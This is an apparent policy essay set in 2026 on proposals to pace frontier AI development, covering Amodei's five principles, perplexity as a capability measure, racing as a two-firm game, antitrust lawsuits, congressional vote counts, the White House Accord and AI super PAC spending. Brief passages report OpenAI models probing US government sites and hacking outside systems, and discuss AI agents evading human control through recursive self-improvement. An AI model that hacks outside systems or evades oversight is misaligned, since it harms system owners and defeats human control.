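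In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with someone neutral to check that everyone was doing so.

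By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies and governments in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. He attributed the change to a security incident at OpenAI that summer and to AI's growing role in building its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

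Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause might answer that regulators could have used the time to build the institutions he now finds missing.

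### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarized the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessment: a developer must assess a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as at release, and must disclose serious incidents.
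2. Testing and auditing: the government or licensed third parties test models, and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A speed limit: a developer must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Pacing: a model that crosses a capability threshold may not proceed to training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

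Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he says compliance alone should not shield a company from liability for harm.

The outline is a stringent compute regime because it includes the power to block training, although most of its requirements would depend on a model's capability rather than on FLOP. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

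This is in some tension with the fifth principle, which would halt any company whose safety work fell behind. In effect, Amodei refuses a halt that would apply to a company no matter how good its safety work was. That rules out the MIRI draft and the general pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, but would still let a regulator stop one company for months.

### What the companies have done alone

OpenAI has halted the development of its most advanced models twice. The first pause came in July after the security incident, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources to safety.

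OpenAI's second pause began on September 25. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, the pause covered training, evaluation and any internal use in which the newest models could operate software tools, but not ChatGPT or the service for outside programmers. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the latest problem had occurred and planned a new one with more safeguards. It promised to resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again.

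OpenAI alone could decide when to resume. By November 18 it had released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause was either fairly short or did not cover that model. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

In its main delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is about half of a three-month gap.

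Anthropic also adopted a version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though safety work is allowed. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its defenses against misuse, and is moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens already moved. Amodei described the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

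In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost laughably short. He calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI, the waits would delay that point by 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström objects that Amodei supports the longer wait but will not adopt it unless his competitors do too.

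### Perplexity as a speedometer

OpenAI's proposal would instead have developers base shared safety standards on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, made the suggestion in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. He published OpenAI's own scores, although he admitted that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

To calculate the score, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigns to each piece of text that actually comes next. The average of −log *p* is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative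 abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct continuation rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47, and the next stage would begin at about 50.

Altman and Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, but they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke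 the rules, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

A limit on perplexity would not weaken as algorithms improve, as a fixed compute cap does, because perplexity falls when a developer gets more from the same compute. But perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have allowed most of the progress of the next three years.

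In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using reasoning models with published weights, the parameters needed to run or modify a model. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose at 52 percent of the rate at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, particularly because a cap would push developers to work harder on everything it doesn't limit.

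Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and carry out tasks. The two companies now agree that they need a common measure but have not agreed on which one to use.

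| Who | What they accept | What they refuse or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the July letter | International work, with American support, on tools for pacing | They ask no company to slow down yet |
| OpenAI's June plan | An outside evaluator | The evaluator cannot block a deployment |
| Anthropic's June framework | Government power to block dangerous deployments | Exempts smaller companies and models |
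| Amodei's November outline | Power to block training as well as release; a wait of 60 to 90 days set by law | A general pause; Anthropic will wait only 14 days alone |
| Altman and Brockman's November proposal | Shared limits, with safeguards shown before each step | No first limit, enforcer or penalty named |
| Kaplan's reply | Publishing loss figures and developing shared measures | Loss on its own as the limit |

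None of these proposals would limit how many chips a developer may own. The developers are asking for the kind of rule that would cost their suppliers least, although there is no evidence that they chose it for that reason.

### Fear, or protection from rivals

One explanation is that the executives mean what they say. Amodei has worked on AI risk since 2016. Hundreds of employees signed the July letter, although many presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. Publishing loss figures helps competitors, and pausing training gives them time to catch up.

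But the sacrifices have been small so far, and some had other benefits. After a series of incidents, OpenAI might have stopped training to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced its delay, according to Parekh. Perhaps investors liked the safety measures, or expected rivals to slow down too.

A less flattering explanation is that leading companies want rules that hold back their competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers quietly supported the same laws because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. In the same year, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company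 can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise more.

Safety rules can easily work this way, because much of their cost is fixed. If Anthropic's framework cost each company $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 10 percent of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, but less than 0.2 percent for Anthropic, which was earning $30 billion a year by spring.

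The timing is also suspicious. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman asked for licences in 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead. A coordinated slowdown tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and Amodei presented it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not think the industry should regulate itself.

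Several details do not fit the theory, though. Start-ups below Anthropic's thresholds would be exempt, and so would a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. A company seeking protection would normally want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from liability, but Amodei opposes both. His waiting period would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would mainly slow the leader while its followers caught up.

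The theory fits better with Amodei's request for tighter export controls on AI chips, because these directly raise costs for Anthropic's Chinese competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three export-control bills that Amodei supports. Amodei defends the controls on security grounds, and he could be right even if his company profits from them.

Yandle's account does not require anyone to be insincere, and a chief executive can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. For legislators, it is more useful to ask when a developer would withdraw its support. A developer seeking protection would do so if the final rule hurt it more than its rivals, while a sincere one might still support the rule.

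### The race as a two-firm game

Developers say they ask for limits because they are stuck in a race that none of them can safely leave on its own. Suppose two equal firms, A and B, can each either slow down or race. If both slow down, each earns 10. A firm that races while the other slows takes 3 from it. If at least one firm races, the resulting risk of disaster lowers each firm's payoff by 5 on average. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

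| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If A expects B to slow down, A should do the same, because 10 is better than 8. If A expects B to race, A should race too, because 5 is better than 2. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the firms can remain stuck racing even though both would prefer to slow down together. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt.

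Suppose a firm gains *x* by racing alone and expects to suffer harm *H* from a race. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is A's better choice when *p* is greater than *x*/*H*. Here *x*/*H* is 3/5, so A must be more than 60 percent confident that B will slow down. With four rivals, any one of which could spoil the slowdown, A would need to be about 88 percent confident in each, assuming their choices are independent.

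If the harm is only 2, racing against a firm that slows down now pays 11, more than the 10 from slowing together, so each firm races whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 8, although both would prefer 10. Trust cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a firm would still race even if it were certain its rival would slow down. A fine of more than 1 for racing would turn the game back into one of assurance, and a fine of more than 3 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other firm does.

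Much of the developers' behavior fits the assurance game. Firms in that position would refuse to slow for long by themselves, but would take short steps that put them at little disadvantage and try to make their conduct visible to one another. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own and asks for a law requiring 60 to 90. It has also invited in outside evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how it divides its compute, which is close to the disclosure that Larsen and Dean want as a first step. OpenAI published its loss curve, and Anthropic responded with its own within two weeks. According to 北京商报, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own and had also suspended non-essential training when OpenAI paused in September.

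A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask everyone to slow down, and might take the same easy steps as a sincere developer, but it would race if the others slowed down. Whether a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much harm each executive privately expects, which outsiders cannot observe. A legislator would therefore be wise to assume that developers are in one and include penalties, which sincere developers should not mind much.

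The game also leaves out some effects of acting alone. Häggström and others want a developer to stop unilaterally and use the halt to raise public alarm, which might lead to a law that binds everyone. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against this strategy, while Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin have defended it. Amodei relies on a milder effect that he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic must race towards superintelligence to have this influence, and that this makes its competitors race as well.

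### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Firms could escape an assurance game by agreeing to slow down together, but American law makes that legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to hold back better products looks a lot like one. If such an agreement harms someone's business or property, they can sue for three times the damage.

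Four consumers sued within about a week of Amodei's first essay, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI, which could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

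The companies can reply that several executives praising the same essay is not an agreement. Courts generally allow firms to make similar decisions if each decides for itself, which may be one reason both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their pauses as their own. Safety would be a weaker defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding and refused to consider their argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that it is up to Congress to decide whether competition is harmful in a particular industry.

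AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of corporate power, took a similar view in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse and offering their own plan for structuring safety talks between companies.

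Suspicion of a broad antitrust exemption is reasonable, because it would let competitors decide among themselves how much to restrict their own products, and nobody would stop them from restricting price competition too. People also disagree about whether AI developers need an exemption at all. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion, or whether that cooperation needs special protection.

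A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired, and courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. Antitrust law therefore gives developers another reason to want legislation. It also makes Larsen and Dean's plan harder to start voluntarily. Each company could publish its compute figures on its own, but a shared 15 percent limit on capabilities research would be the sort of agreement the consumers are suing over.

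### The case against the developers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the most prominent business leader to disagree with Amodei's September proposal. Besides Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had backed it within hours, according to Parekh.

Huang's disagreement with Amodei predates the proposal. In Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that developers who want AI to be safe should build it in the open. In early 2026 he added that constant predictions of disaster discourage the investment that would make AI safer and more useful, and that executives who ask for regulation are advocating for their own companies.

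Amodei has denied ever saying that only Anthropic should build AI, and his proposals would apply to Anthropic first. Huang also has commercial interests, since a freeze on chips could cost Nvidia most of its sales, and the export controls that Amodei wants would keep the company out of a large market. Those interests do not make Huang wrong, just as Anthropic's lead does not make Amodei wrong. Huang's point about investment has some merit, because safety researchers also need powerful models and expensive chips. But it is a stronger argument against a freeze than against a rule that moves researchers and compute from capabilities to safety.

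Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Openness lets thousands of outsiders study a model and customers use it without depending on its maker. These developers would struggle to comply with a law that lets regulators reverse a release, because they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Regulators would have to decide before publication, and might reasonably be stricter with an open model than with one that its developer can withdraw.

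The high thresholds in Anthropic's framework partly address this complaint, since they would exempt most open-weight models today, though fewer as those models grow. The exemption also makes regulation harder, because anyone can continue training a published model, and Ivanov's figures suggest that later training adds a lot of capability without changing perplexity. A limit applied only at release would not account for that added capability.

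Developers that have not joined create the largest problem for those that have. Parekh's list of executives who quickly supported Amodei includes nobody from Meta or any Chinese company. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but an employee's signature does not commit the company. An American law could bind Meta, but only the Chinese government could bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but he says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, four to nine delays like Anthropic's would use up that lead.

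## How a bill could be blocked in Washington

An act of Congress could bind every American developer, including those that never agreed to slow down. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their leaders say AI will be a priority. Democrats will be able to pass a bill through the House on their own. In the Senate they will be four votes short of ending a filibuster, and in both chambers they will be well short of the votes to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes mandatory rules.

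### The vote count

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, at least 87 more than Republicans (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Runoffs on December 12 will settle the last two seats, both in Louisiana (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats, including two held by senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Bernie Sanders is one of the two.

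| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a House vote without the committee's consent | 218 signatures | 260 | 0 |
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 (42 Democrats to spare) |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate, or change its filibuster rule | 51 | 56 | 0 (5 Democrats to spare) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30, or 28 if Democrats win both runoffs |
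| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats need 51 votes to pass a bill in the Senate because a Republican vice president would break a tie. The table assumes that every member votes and, except where it lists votes to spare, that no Democrat defects. The second assumption is optimistic for a strict limit on compute. If one in ten Democrats voted against overriding a veto, supporters would need 56 House Republicans, about a third of the party's members there, and 17 of the 44 Republican senators.

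### Committees and party leaders

Most bills die without a vote because a committee chair never takes them up. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, is a good test case because its permanent ban and pause make it the strictest proposal from any member of Congress. It had no bill number when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January.

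A bill that creates a department, imposes prison terms and directs American diplomacy would probably go to several committees, and any of their chairs could delay it. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", which doesn't sound like support for a ban. Supporters could bypass the chairs with a discharge petition, which forces a House vote if 218 members sign it. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, which Casar chairs, had only about a hundred members before the midterms. Even if all of them signed, the petition would need more than a hundred other signatures, many from Democrats who would be defying their own leaders.

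The bill's known endorsers give it moral support but few votes. According to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group and seemingly a natural ally, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

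Democratic leaders plan milder measures. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, said in September that lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). Chuck Schumer, the next Senate majority leader, has said that protecting households from the energy costs of data centers is a priority. Representative Lori Trahan plans one bill to require independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and another to clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. A testing law would be a stringent compute regime only if a failed test could stop a developer from training or running a model.

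The Senate Democrats' leadership contest shows roughly where the party stands. Senator Chris Van Hollen challenged Schumer with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee on AI. He also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Depending on its wording, that ban could stop a developer from running certain research on its own chips, so it comes closer to a compute limit than anything Schumer has promised. A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that Senate Democrats would address AI's serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation".

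Sanders backed Van Hollen for leader, but Van Hollen lost on December 1 with 12 votes (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). The vote is weak evidence about support for a pause, because those senators were choosing a leader and may have had little interest in AI. But the winner controls the Senate's schedule and has not promised a vote on a pause.

The large Democratic majority in the House also weakens the party's small factions. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that such factions have a lot of influence when a majority is narrow. If every Republican opposed an AI bill, 43 Democrats would now have to join them to defeat it. The Progressive Caucus has enough members to do that, but they would have to vote down a safety bill because they wanted a stronger one.

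### Sixty votes in the Senate

Senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. Political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, quoted in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), thinks most bills can't get 60 votes because Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is almost the only Republican likely to join the Democrats.

AI may be an exception. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to take part in a federal testing program before deploying advanced systems. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Four Republican senators might vote for compulsory testing, but they seem much less likely to vote for a bill by Sanders that could send AI developers to prison.

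Democrats could instead weaken or abolish the filibuster, which takes only 51 votes. Bernstein considers 56 seats almost ideal for this, since the change could pass even if a few Democrats voted against it. The party is considering five kinds of reform but is divided over them, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Democrats also have little to gain from reform before 2029, because Trump could veto whatever they passed. Bernstein expects the filibuster in its current form to end if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. That would make a compute limit easier to adopt, but also easier to repeal.

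A tax on compute could pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending. But a Senate rule allows members to remove provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. Calero's rising tax on research compute might survive that test, though the accompanying cap probably would not. A high enough tax could achieve much of what a cap would, but the president could still veto the bill.

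### The veto, and the reasons behind it

A veto would be harder to override in the Senate than in the House, because supporters would need a quarter of Senate Republicans, compared with about a sixth of House Republicans. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, when it enacted the annual defense bill in January 2021. Trump had opposed that bill partly because it did not repeal a law protecting online platforms from lawsuits.

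Democrats may try to attach AI rules to a bill of that kind, which Congress has to pass every year. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto money that the Pentagon or other agencies need. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the brokerage Raymond James, told Reuters that this is possible and that a crisis could also build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He thinks "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". A short testing requirement would be easier to attach than a pause, since a defense bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate and its managers avoid additions that might stop it from passing.

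Trump's main argument against limits is that the United States is in a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September, adding that America was ahead "by a lot" and would stay there. That week he also told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His other reasons are economic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He has also offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. His administration also suspects that companies asking for limits want protection from competitors.

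A serious objection to the Sanders–Casar bill is that China could get ahead during an American pause. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the pause could begin before China had agreed to anything. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, worries about authoritarian states getting ahead.

The argument about China is weaker against a short delay. If America leads by a lot, it would still be ahead after losing a few months. If the lead is small, even a brief pause could let China catch up, but then Trump is wrong that the lead is large. The argument is weaker still against limits that would bind both countries, which Representative Ro Khanna and others want Trump to negotiate with China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump's complaint about globalists is a separate objection to international control itself. Someone who firmly held both views would reject a national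 limit because it would not bind China, and would also reject a global one because it would put America under international control.

In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Associated Press gave the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds". After the midterms, Reuters still gave any AI legislation "steep odds" while Trump is president. The elections removed the Republican leaders who could have kept the bill off the floor, but Trump can still veto it, and the elections did not produce the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Unless Republicans change their minds, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029. A modest testing law attached to a defense bill has a realistic chance, though probably less than even.

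### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with him on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

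1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

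The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. A company could comply fully without telling the government how much compute it uses, so in that respect the accord is weaker than even a reporting rule.

Voluntary pledges might displace law by making a problem look solved and by giving politicians who already oppose a law an alternative to cite. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett showed in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why companies might want this result. If organizing a political campaign is costly for the public, an industry can make a small voluntary improvement that leaves citizens with too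 little to gain from fighting for a stricter law.

But pledges can also make later laws easier to pass. Once a company has hired auditors and formed a board committee, a law requiring them adds little to its costs, and it may want its competitors to pay for them too. California's SB 53, for example, requires safety frameworks that several large developers had already promised to publish. The accord's signers agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

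Two months of evidence support the second view, at least for Congress and the companies. After the signing, Democrats announced more AI bills, and Amodei published an outline for a law with much stronger powers. The independent evaluations that Trahan and Van Hollen want are close to the accord's third layer, so six of the largest companies would have trouble arguing that outside testing is impractical. Self-policing also became harder to defend on the day of the signing, when, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

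The first view fits the White House better. Trump opposed mandatory rules before the accord, but the accord gives him a more respectable reason for a veto. Republicans in Congress can cite the same reason when they vote to sustain it. The accord may therefore make a testing law easier to write without making it easier to enact under this president.

The companies' promises do much less to prepare for a compute cap, because they don't include a common measure of compute, records of how the companies use their chips or limits of any kind. A future regulator could take over the auditors but would have to set up the measurement, record-keeping and limits itself.

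### What campaign money bought

Industry groups might also influence the Republicans whose votes an override would require. The main tool voters see is the super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation, with national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

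$79 million is very little for companies of this size. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about that much on capital projects every fifty minutes in the third quarter. If AI companies began to think a freeze on chips was likely, they could afford to spend many times more on politics, and Olson's theory of small groups predicts that they would.

The two networks' largest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, almost twice as much. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could count this as a win, but the seat will probably go to someone with similar views on AI.

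Among November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where two PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

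Neither these results nor a long list of victories would prove whether the money had an effect. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By the count in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If its money had no influence and each competitive race was a coin toss, its candidates would be expected to win 83 of these 92 races, or 90 percent. They won 84, or 91 percent.

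A bad record is just as hard to interpret. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. If each race were a coin toss, that side would lose nine or more about 7 percent of the time, so bad luck is a possible explanation. A better one is that Republicans did badly everywhere, which would have hurt any group that backed many of them in close races. Most of the money on the losing side probably came from crypto, since Fairshake spent $58.6 million on three general-election defeats. The results are therefore poor evidence of a revolt against AI donors in particular.

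To measure a super PAC's effect on elections, a researcher would need to compare similar races with and without its money. That comparison would still miss politicians who change their position to avoid becoming a target, and this influence matters most for a compute limit. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress comes from this fear, and that their losses have reduced it. If that is also true of AI PACs, the best evidence will come from votes in 2027, especially those of Republicans in safe seats who worry more about losing a primary than losing to a Democrat.

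Lobbying receives less attention than campaign spending but may matter more in committee, where few voters are watching. In their federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying and OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 a year earlier. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on and leave out advertising and research grants. They show growth but are little help in estimating how much a company spent against any particular rule.

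The evidence that money buys access is stronger. In an experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available more than three times as often when the group described the attendees as donors rather than only as constituents. A meeting does not guarantee a vote, but in a dispute over how to define a training run or count FLOPs, a company's engineers may be the only experts a staff member hears from.

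### After a bill becomes law

A president whose veto was overridden would still be in charge of enforcing the law. In 2024 large bipartisan majorities in Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and the app kept running in the United States for about a year until a deal was complete. He could treat a compute limit the same way, although developers might hesitate to rely on his promise not to enforce it if a later president could still prosecute them.

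The Sanders–Casar bill would rely on the executive branch more than most laws do, because it leaves the rules for advanced AI to a new department. Trump would choose the department's head, with the Senate's approval. He could leave the post empty, and the pause would remain law with nobody to enforce it. Or he could have the department quickly write weak rules and end the pause. A statute with its own numerical limit would give him less room to do this, but the number would become outdated as algorithms improved.

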